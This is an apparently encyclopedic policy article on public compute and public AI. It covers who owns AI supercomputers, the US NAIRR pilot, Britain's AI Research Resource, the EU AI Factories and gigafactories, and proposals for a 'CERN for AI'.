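# Public compute and public AI as a response to private concentration in AI

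## Private control of AI and what public provision could change

Governments and civil society groups use public compute and public AI to supply artificial intelligence, or the means to make it, outside the ordinary market. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Public compute is compute that the state at least partly pays for and allocates by public rules rather than by price alone. Public AI is a broader term, which the movement of that name uses for models, services and infrastructure with public access, public accountability and lasting public control.

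Governments provided computing power long before the current AI boom. US defence agencies paid for much of the early work on supercomputers, and in 2019 the leading machine for AI was still Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A few companies now control most of the compute, the leading models and the main routes to users, and public provision is meant to counter that concentration.

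### What compute does

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, divides compute into hardware, software and infrastructure. The hardware is mainly GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once and were first designed for video games. The software includes Nvidia's CUDA, which developers need in order to use Nvidia's GPUs. The infrastructure is servers, cables and cooling.

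A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that finds them. A program feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Training costs more as the number of parameters and the amount of text increase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, records leading models trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in runs of more than 100 days.

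Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. A single answer takes little computation, but OpenAI has around a billion users, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

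The final training run for a released model accounts for a small part of what a company spends on research compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A public body that budgets for one large run may therefore have only a tenth of the money it needs to develop a model. It could need less if it copied methods that leading companies had already found to work, which Epoch AI thinks a follower could do for a fraction of the original cost.

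### How the layers depend on one another

Nvidia and a few other companies design AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Data-centre operators install the chips, cloud companies rent out the resulting compute, developers use it to train models, and other firms build services on those models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found high concentration and barriers to entry along this supply chain. A shortage at one stage, or a supplier's refusal to sell, affects every later stage.

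Some companies work at several layers at once. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, rents out cloud compute, trains the Gemini models and puts AI into its search engine. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, warns that such firms can favour their own products, bundle AI with services people already use and make it costly for customers to leave. A government that builds one layer itself can still depend on private companies for the others. Its data centre may need Nvidia chips, for example, or its public model may run on Microsoft's cloud.

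### Who owns the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the best long-run record of who owns AI supercomputers. By its count, companies owned less than 40% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership make up the remainder.

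No comprehensive public dataset of AI supercomputers existed, so Pilz and colleagues made one. They ran automated web searches over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, and verified the candidates by hand. They also drew on company announcements and on the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. They included a system if its AI chips were on a single campus and it reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They classified a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university owned it, and mixed if it was jointly owned or was a private project that got more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

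The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the true private share is probably above 80%. The dataset's minimum size has a small opposite effect because it excludes small public systems. By March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and a new university cluster with 1,000 of the same chips would have been too small to include. Neither bias looks large enough to cancel the trend, and hardware costs are consistent with it. Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems.

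Newer estimates start from chip sales and divide them among the buyers. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second with those of an Nvidia H100, so a million Google chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million.

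These are estimates from company accounts and analysts' figures, and they leave out chips smuggled into China. They also don't list governments or universities separately. The 29% outside the five hyperscalers includes Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies and xAI as well as whatever the public sector holds, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of the public share.

Owning compute is also different from using it. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, with 90% intervals.

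| Developer | Compute in use, million H100-equivalents | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own |

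The medians add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by then. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs advertising, recommendation and search systems.

### Three kinds of private control

Cloud companies have most of the control over who gets compute. Universities can rent from them, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford. Cloud companies can also give partners better prices or keep scarce chips for their own laboratories.

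Who can build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, depends on money and skill as well as chips. Stanford HAI counts 95 models from 2025 in the broader category of notable models. Industry produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front.

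This second kind of control is looser than one would expect from those sums. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model typically stays the best at its price for only a few months. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have helped by giving newcomers something to build on. However, almost all the leading developers are companies in the United States or China.

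Developers also set the price and permitted uses of their models and decide whether they stay available. They released 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, a remote connection that the developer can meter, change or close, and withheld the training code for 80. Fully open models, with parameters, code and training data all published or documented, are rare. Competition has helped users by lowering prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But a company that charges less can still choose whom it serves, and the OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition.

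The same company does not always hold all three kinds of control. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet they set the terms for a large share of the world's AI users. Oracle mainly rents its chips to others. A policy that loosens one kind of control may leave the other two unchanged.

### Four ways public provision might weaken it

The most modest aim of public provision is to give computing access to people who cannot afford market prices. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, the UK's AI Research Resource and the EU's AI Factories, which offer AI computing and support around a public supercomputer, all have this aim. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need only small groups of GPUs and help using them, so fairly small sums could make a difference. Hours of use would be a poor measure of success, because laboratories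 that already know how to apply for supercomputer time may take most of the hours. Better evidence would be new kinds of users and projects that would not otherwise have happened. A programme could look for such projects by comparing applicants who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed it.

A public supplier could also compete with private ones. Economists use the term "public option" for a public service that people can choose alongside private ones, and its presence can push private suppliers to offer better terms. If that worked, customers would switch, or private prices and conditions would improve where the public service opened. Vouchers for commercial clouds cannot do this, since they send customers to the incumbents. However, a public supplier would struggle to match the incumbents' scale. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a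 year from 2019 to 2025 and that of private clusters 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public computing power grew by half every year. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the American pilot at roughly 5,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using about 350 times as much computing power by the end of 2025. A public rival in a narrow field, such as a neglected language or a service for hospitals, looks much more plausible than a rival to the hyperscalers.

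Independent scrutiny of advanced AI models needs less compute than developing them. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees dedicated compute to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests these models. This would succeed if outside testers found faults that the developers had missed or not disclosed, and the developers or a regulator then acted on them. Testers also need access to the models. They can run an open-weight model on public machines and examine it as they like, but for a closed model they depend on the access the company grants, unless the law gives them more.

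Public provision might give governments bargaining power. A ministry that can run a service on its own machines can walk away from a bad contract, and several ministries that buy together can ask for more. Evidence of this would be contracts with lower prices, the right to move data and software to another supplier, or conditions that the seller had previously refused. Davies and Vipra's interviewees also described the opposite effect, in which governments that seek hardware explicitly for AI narrow their choice of sellers, weaken their own position, and send money to companies that already dominate the market.

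### Paying, owning and deciding

The word "public" causes much of the confusion in this debate because it can refer to who pays, who owns or who decides. Davies and Vipra describe five ways of delivering public compute. The state can buy, own and run the machines itself, work through an independent body, share a project with companies, subsidise a private provider, or give users vouchers. All five use public money, but public ownership is certain only when the state buys the machines itself.

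*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, includes control in its definition of public AI. A summary on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Public AI*, describes this as democratic control of AI infrastructure, with mechanisms for collective decisions and accountability.

Suppose a health ministry spends €50 million on vouchers so that hospitals can run an AI assistant on a commercial cloud. The cloud company chooses which models to offer, decides whose jobs run first when chips are scarce, and after two years withdraws the model the hospitals have organized their work around. Buying chips would have reduced the hospitals' wait for computing time, but the ministry would still have had no say over a model it could use only through the company's API.

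Supporters of public provision disagree about what the state should supply. Some favour shared computing that researchers and small firms could use to train and study their own models. Others hold that only a public effort at the frontier can match the leading companies. Their main proposals are a "CERN for AI", which would be an international laboratory modelled on the European particle-physics centre, and the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which would each have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and a mix of public and private funding. The Public AI movement wants AI to be run as a public service, open to everyone and accountable to them. Sceptics reply that these proposals either leave private control intact, because the money goes to the same chipmakers and cloud companies, or move control to the state, which may be no easier for citizens to hold to account.

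## Shared public computing for researchers and small firms

People outside the large AI companies can study, check and build AI models only if somebody supplies the compute. Nagar and Eaves give an economic reason for the state to supply it. Much university research is a public good, because anyone can use a published result without leaving less for others. The laboratory that produced the result captures little of its value, so it cannot outbid companies for chips even when its work is worth more to society than theirs. As more research needs AI, the market alone will give researchers too little compute.

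Independent checks on AI models have the same problem, because finding a fault mostly benefits the public. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used public computing to test whether AI coding assistants could be made to insert malicious code into output that looked normal, and found a new kind of attack. Northeastern University is building the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers examine the calculations inside large language models. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, describes both projects. Davies and Vipra add that when universities lack compute, AI specialists leave for industry, leaving fewer people who can independently assess the companies' models.

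Start-ups have a weaker claim to public compute than researchers do, because investors will often pay for a promising product. Nagar and Eaves accept that American start-ups may be able to rely on private finance. Public compute could matter more to start-ups in countries where investors are scarce.

### What the United States planned

In 2020 Congress told the NSF to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a shared service for researchers and students at American universities, non-profits and small businesses. Users would reach computing, data, software and training through one website.

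The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million at two-year intervals. It expected each round of equipment to last six years, and staggering the purchases would keep some of the equipment up to date. An independent operating body would cost another $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million a year.

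Federal agencies would fund organisations outside the operating body to provide hardware, and Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that these third parties would own most of the resources. A third party could be a university supercomputing centre or a cloud company, so the plan left open how public the machines would be. Researchers could get computing time from an agency's quota or by applying for peer review, which would have separate tracks for small first projects and large ones.

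### What the pilot supplied

The NSF launched a much smaller pilot in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden. Davies and Vipra put its funding at $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from private contributors, much of it in services rather than cash.

Most of the federal partners contributed data or expertise. According to the NSF, the Department of Agriculture offered its 2022 farm census, and NASA offered datasets and help with adapting models. The Department of Energy pledged computing time on Summit, which had been the leading AI machine five years earlier.

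Companies pledged much of the newer computing. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Those two pledges equal more than 60% of the private total Davies and Vipra report. Other gifts were small. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety and social effects, and Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to Claude.

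A team applies through the pilot's website, which lists the supercomputers, cloud services, datasets and models on offer. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) notes that access depends on the merit of the research. A team can begin with a "startup allocation", where "startup" means a small first project, not a young company. Researchers at Cornell University used one to build KnotGym, a simulation in which AI models try to tie and untie knots in a rope. The models managed simple untying tasks but did worse as the knots became more complex.

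*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects over the same period. These numbers show that demand exists and that the service reached well beyond a few famous universities. They are much weaker evidence that the research depended on the pilot, although the NSF reports that many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without it.

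Nagar and Eaves published their figure of about 5,000 H100s for the pilot on the legal and policy site Lawfare in August 2025. They based it on a total of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, which they attribute to "simple calculations" without showing them. Dividing that total by 5,000 gives about 754 trillion operations a second per chip, which matches Nvidia's rating for one version of the H100 at 16-bit precision. However, the chipmaker Cerebras alone pledged up to four exaFLOPS to the pilot, more than the whole estimate. The total probably leaves out some pledges or counts them differently, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

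Divided evenly among 900 teams, 5,000 H100s would give each team five or six chips. Projects run at different times, so a team could have had more than that for a few months. This is enough to adapt an existing model, train a small one or test how a larger one fails. Nagar and Eaves think 5,000 chips are too few for the country's researchers as a whole, and they are probably right, since a single university group training a model from scratch could use a large share of them.

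### An operations center without new chips

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 the NSF announced a permanent operations center instead. It awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the new center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

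The award pays for coordination. Staff will build and run a national website, bring together the organisations that supply computing and data, train users and answer their questions. Bruch's list of tasks does not include buying large numbers of chips. NAIRR users will still depend on company contributions and on machines that agencies fund separately, such as the large NSF computing facility that the Texas center leads.

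Coordination is worth funding because a team that can't set up its software can't use free chips. But the award comes to $7 million a year, while the task force thought the operating body would need at least $55 million.

Congress has not funded the rest of the plan either. Its 2026 budget gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, while the task force's plan averages more than $400 million a year. The NSF's wider budget is also in doubt. Congress approved $8.75 billion for 2026, but the administration requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. In May 2026, a House committee voted for $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026, O'Toole reports in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill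 With NSF Cut*.

NAIRR also lacks a law establishing it. President Trump revoked the order behind the pilot, and although an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still running, a later administration could close it without legislation, just as Biden's opened it. The CREATE AI Act, which members of both parties first introduced in July 2023, would establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved the current House version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, but LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September.

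MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR* reports that the money for the House bill would come from donations by federal agencies and industry, with no new federal appropriation. If Congress passed the bill in that form, NAIRR would have a permanent legal basis but would still have to ask its suppliers for chips. The committee added a requirement that NAIRR's resources be interoperable, according to the House Science Committee Republicans, which should make it easier for a team to move from one supplier to another.

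### Britain's university machines

Britain's AI Research Resource started with computers instead of computing credits. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, a smaller machine at the University of Cambridge, uses Intel chips. Researchers apply for time on the machines, which is awarded on the merit of their projects.

These machines fill a gap left by ARCHER2, Britain's national research supercomputer, which contains only general-purpose processors. Such processors suit many scientific simulations but are poor at training AI models, and some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees called buying it the wrong bet. A state that buys its own machines risks being stuck with unsuitable hardware, whereas one that hands out cloud credits can switch to newer hardware when it appears.

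Public ownership also exposed the programme to changes of government. In 2024 the new Labour government shelved money for the AI Research Resource and for a much larger supercomputer in Edinburgh, which Davies and Vipra costed at around £900 million over five to six years. The government later reversed course and committed £750 million to Edinburgh, according to *The European Union’s AI Factories* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface. Davies and Vipra's interviewees complained that Britain has no long-term plan, so researchers have to argue for each national machine from scratch.

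In its compute roadmap, the government now promises to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI alone would take about 109,000 of its chips, or a smaller number of newer ones. That would be far more than researchers need for small experiments, and public bodies could use it to train sizeable models if the government allocated the time that way.

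### The EU's nineteen AI Factories

The EU's programme is the largest of the three. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, had selected thirteen AI Factories before October 2025 and added six that month. Interface puts the investment at €10 billion. Most of the original thirteen grew out of existing supercomputers. Jupiter, in Jülich, Germany, has 24,000 Nvidia chips, and MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, has 4,480.

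Researchers, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms can use the factories for free. New users can start a trial on part of a machine within two working days. Projects in the "fast lane" get access within four working days and can use up to 50,000 GPU-hours over up to three months. That is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for the full three months. Larger projects wait up to ten working days and can run for up to a year.

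Interface compared the thirteen original factories by their hardware, access rules, partner organisations and regional economies. It concluded that they suit research better than business. Eleven have a university or research institute among their partners, but only three offer links to funders or a wider network of grants. Nine cover at least five industries, and only the one in Stuttgart concentrates entirely on its region's main strength, engineering and manufacturing. A firm can't expand its use as quickly as it could on a commercial cloud, and may have to reapply when its allotted time runs out.

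The hardware is good enough to train medium-sized models. Developers used the Finnish and German machines to train TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters. Interface expects firms mostly to test ideas and adapt existing models, and then to go elsewhere. Interface based this forecast on how the factories are set up, and the study did not measure how firms had used them.

Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) looked more closely at demand in Poland, which has two AI factories. The researchers held ten interviews of about 45 minutes each: five with start-ups, four with industry associations and research bodies, and one with Cyfronet, the Kraków computing centre that hosts the GAIA factory. Three of the start-ups work in health, one in space and one in defence.

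All five start-ups said that the cost of compute held them back. Four mainly wanted to train models, and none described large language models as its core business. One wanted a decision on its application within four weeks. Six of the ten interviewees worried about protecting intellectual property. Six named data as a bottleneck, partly because Polish public bodies keep their data in separate systems and little Polish text is available for training, problems that free chips would not solve.

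Neither Polish factory was running when the interviews took place, so the start-ups described what they expected to need. The five firms, all in regulated industries, also don't represent European business in general. Still, these firms need compute for quite different products, which counters the claim that Europe has too few frontier developers to need public compute. The study cannot show that the factories will produce companies that would not otherwise have existed.

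It also found a legal obstacle to free access for firms. EuroHPC and the host country each pay half the cost of a factory and control half its capacity. An EU rule allows firms to use the EuroHPC half for free. Poland had not yet settled how to give firms free computing on the national half without breaking EU limits on state aid, which stop governments from distorting competition with selective subsidies. Cyfronet's coordinator thought other countries would face the same problem.

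### Whether the suppliers gain most

The objection that shared computing strengthens the companies it is meant to counterbalance predates all of these programmes. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes, told the NAIRR task force to abandon the idea. They argued that no institution independent of the big technology companies could build computing on that scale in the near future, so the government would have to license it from those companies. The companies would gain public money and new users, and by supplying researchers' software tools they would influence what counts as AI research. Regulators would then find it harder to act against firms that a national programme depended on.

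Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still sceptical after the pilot began. Part of the forecast has proved correct. Private contributions to the pilot exceeded federal ones, and Nvidia agreed to run workshops for users as well as lend them chips. Davies and Vipra found that many governments similarly depend on hardware companies to train people in the software that runs on the companies' chips, a dependence the companies can exploit.

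The 2021 warning about public money applies less to the pilot, because the companies mostly donated their services. They are likely to gain influence and customers in return. Donors decide what to give and when to stop, and a doctoral student who learns on Azure credits may keep using Azure after the credits run out. Nobody has yet shown how often users stay with the donor, and it would be worth following teams after their grants end to find out.

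The two institutes also wanted the money to go to scholarships, law, social science and community groups that study AI's effects without large computers. That work needs funding, but it can't replace the Louisiana team's tests on coding assistants, which required computing power.

Supporters of public compute can reply that the suppliers' power depends on how a programme is designed. If a public body owns the machines, no company can withdraw them or decide which models run on them. If reviewers award computing time on merit or under published rules, a supplier can't favour its partners. The three programmes meet these conditions to different degrees.

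| Programme | Ownership of the machines | Allocation of time | Remaining dependence on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Factories | Public | Published access rules, with free use for researchers and small firms | Chips, and commercial clouds once a firm outgrows the factory |
| UK AI Research Resource | Public, at universities | Research merit | Chips |
| NAIRR | Mixed: public supercomputers and company clouds | Research merit | Chips, cloud credits and access to closed models |

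The British and European machines largely meet both conditions. NAIRR meets the allocation condition, but it meets the ownership condition only when a team uses a federal or university computer.

Cyfronet expects successful start-ups to leave the GAIA AI factory for a commercial cloud or their own machines, which frees capacity for other firms. This helps new firms start, but it may also create future customers for Amazon or Microsoft. Most of the Polish firms would probably accept an American cloud if it guaranteed storage in Europe, ownership of their work and independent security audits. Four of the ten interviewees asked for standard software that would let them switch between public and commercial machines. Such software would make it easier for firms to leave the factory, but also to leave their first cloud company for a cheaper one.

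Publicly owned supercomputers still depend on private chipmakers. Jupiter, MareNostrum 5 and Isambard-AI all run on Nvidia hardware. Public buyers can choose a rival's chips, and Finland's LUMI uses AMD while Dawn uses Intel, but software written for Nvidia's CUDA does not run unchanged on AMD's system. Davies and Vipra recommend that public centres reserve some capacity for testing hardware from smaller firms, and that regulators consider making Nvidia give competitors fair access to CUDA. Computing centres can reserve the capacity themselves, but requiring access to CUDA would take a competition authority.

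## Public money for frontier models: CERN for AI and the EU gigafactories

Shared computing lets outsiders study and adapt AI models, but the companies that build frontier models still decide who may use them and on what terms. Supporters of a larger public effort think a government can escape those terms only if it can build a frontier model, alone or with other governments.

### The case for pooling

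A government can regulate a foreign developer, but banning the developer's model would hurt the country's own hospitals if they rely on it and have no substitute. In a June 2026 report, quoted in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission warned that reliance on the largest cloud companies exposes European data to foreign access and puts the continuity of services at risk. The report listed the EU's top five cloud providers, all of which are American.

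Free time on an AI Factory gives a start-up a few dozen chips, which is too few to train a frontier model. Most governments can't afford to train one. The investment is too large for any single European government or company, according to *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. The report counted about 32,000 AI chips in the EU's shared supercomputers, most of them from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

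They also argue that scale attracts researchers. Of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71% still work there and more than 13% have left for the United States. They regard making frontier AI safe as an unsolved scientific problem, and think Europe should not leave it to foreign companies or expect regulation alone to solve it. A public laboratory with its own frontier model could work on that problem without asking a company for access.

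Open-weight models somewhat weaken the case for a public frontier model. A ministry can download one, run it on its own machines and keep it for as long as it likes. But developers could stop publishing these models, and the most capable model at any moment may be available only through its developer's API. The value of a public frontier model therefore depends on the task and on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones. The lag hardly matters for summarising planning applications, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers who use the best models.

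### What CERN is, and what the proposals borrow

Twelve countries founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, when their scientists were leaving for the United States and no European country could match the superpowers' research on its own. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to how it is set up. A treaty requires the member countries to fund it for the long term, so a change of government doesn't end a project. All the money is public. Each country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. Researchers gather at one site for a few months or years, then take home what they have learned.

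The comparison with CERN is limited because an AI laboratory would have to compete with companies for staff and chips, while no company was trying to find the Higgs boson before CERN did. The laboratory's main product would also have immediate commercial and military uses, so it would face decisions about secrecy and access that physicists rarely face.

Juijn and colleagues would pool money and talent as CERN does, but give companies a larger role. They propose spending €30–35 billion over three years on one central hub for researchers and between one and five computing sites. Companies could build on the centre's research and, after screening, help fund it.

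A year later, the think tank set out the institution in more detail in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The design borrows much from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to choose and fund outside teams. The new body would give its directors the same freedom, and would also employ its own teams for work that needs close collaboration or security. A board of member countries would have final control, and two expert boards would review whether the work served the mission and how the centre scaled up and deployed its models. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. The centre would earn some income from licences and from renting out spare compute.

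Hoos and Irgens want a single pan-European research centre that is closer to the original CERN, with its own treaty and independence from both industry and the Commission. The two designs differ most on who could put pressure on the laboratory. A company that has paid for part of a model will probably want early or exclusive use of it. Purely public funding avoids that, but governments would then have to pay the full cost.

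Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking like EuroHPC as the legal form. EU governments could create one faster than they could ratify a treaty, but its funding would depend on the EU's budget rounds. A treaty would better protect a laboratory that has to last for decades. The Joint Undertaking is more realistic if the aim is to build a competitive model this decade.

### How the gigafactories work

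Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission has since likened its gigafactories to one. Hoos and Irgens reply that the Commission is using the name for something else, and the official call for bids largely supports their claim.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), groups of companies, public bodies and investors will build and run them. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), each consortium pays for the building, the equipment and the running costs. Once the site is running, the EU and the participating states buy computing time there for five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment,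 and the states must at least match them, so public buyers cover about a third of that cost. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment to qualify for the maximum EU contribution of €1 billion.

The public share of the whole programme is about €10 billion, half from the EU and half from member states, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. The EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states and the European Parliament have not yet adopted.

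Public buyers will receive their computing time partly as platforms for developing models and partly as ready-made AI services, which suit public offices and small firms. The consortium sells the remaining capacity. A Public Governance Body must approve major changes of ownership or purpose, and any access for foreign organisations that raises security concerns. These powers are substantial, but they mostly allow the body to block proposals.

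Under one clause, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to supply a public buyer that needs an undivided block of chips for a very large training run. A public laboratory training a frontier model therefore could not count on having most of a gigafactory to itself for several months.

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In October, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for complicated contracts often submit at the last moment.

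The later delays are better evidence of the obstacles. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budget procedures and commit their money. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the deadline for large projects had been extended again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time. One expected bidder is a Spanish group that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. They would then have up to 18 months to open their gigafactories, so a consortium that uses all of that time would open in the second half of 2028.

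### A public prize for an open model

The gigafactory call funds machines but doesn't specify what will be trained on them. The Commission launched a separate competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, to develop a model. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*, a private company had to lead each entry, and entrants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes the planned model as open-source, with more than 400 billion parameters and support for all 24 official EU languages.

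EuroHPC JU (2026) promised the winner up to 2.5% of its total computing capacity for a year, which Domyn calls one of the largest single allocations of AI compute the EU has ever granted. It is still small for a frontier model. Four of the main EuroHPC machines, Jupiter, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5, have about 54,000 AI chips between them, and 2.5% of that is roughly 1,350. If each chip were as fast as an H100 (about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision) and ran at 40% of its peak for a year, together they would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Juijn and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10^25.

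Newer EuroHPC machines would raise the total, and the older chips in Leonardo and LUMI would lower it. EUROPA can also get more from its allocation by using a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each word. It could well produce a useful open model, especially for languages that American companies neglect. But 400 billion parameters alone would not make it a frontier model, because performance also depends on the amount of computation and good data used in training. Nothing about the prize suggests that EUROPA will have as much of either as the leading companies.

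Other programmes fund research teams or new laboratories. RAISE, the Commission's pilot for AI in science, draws on the EU research budget. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative is meant to bring together Europe's leading companies and academics to work on advanced models. In Germany, the federal innovation agency SPRIND funds Next Frontier AI, a competition for teams that want to found frontier laboratories. Grant recipients normally own what they make, so the public gets a say over access only if the funder makes that a condition of the grant.

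| Proposal or programme | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | EU, member countries and screened companies | The new institution | The institution, under a board of member countries |
| CERN for AI (Hoos and Irgens) | Governments only | A research centre founded by treaty | The centre's governing body |
| AI gigafactories | Consortia, with public bodies as guaranteed customers | The consortium owns the site, and users keep their models | Public buyers for their share, the consortium for the rest |
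| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EuroHPC, in computing time | The EUROPA consortium | Nobody after release, because anyone can download the model |

Only the two CERN proposals would give governments lasting control of a frontier model, and neither has been implemented. EUROPA's openness is valuable because it would prevent a company from withdrawing the model, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to train the next version.

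### Size and timing

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the seven sites together would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI was using in December 2025.

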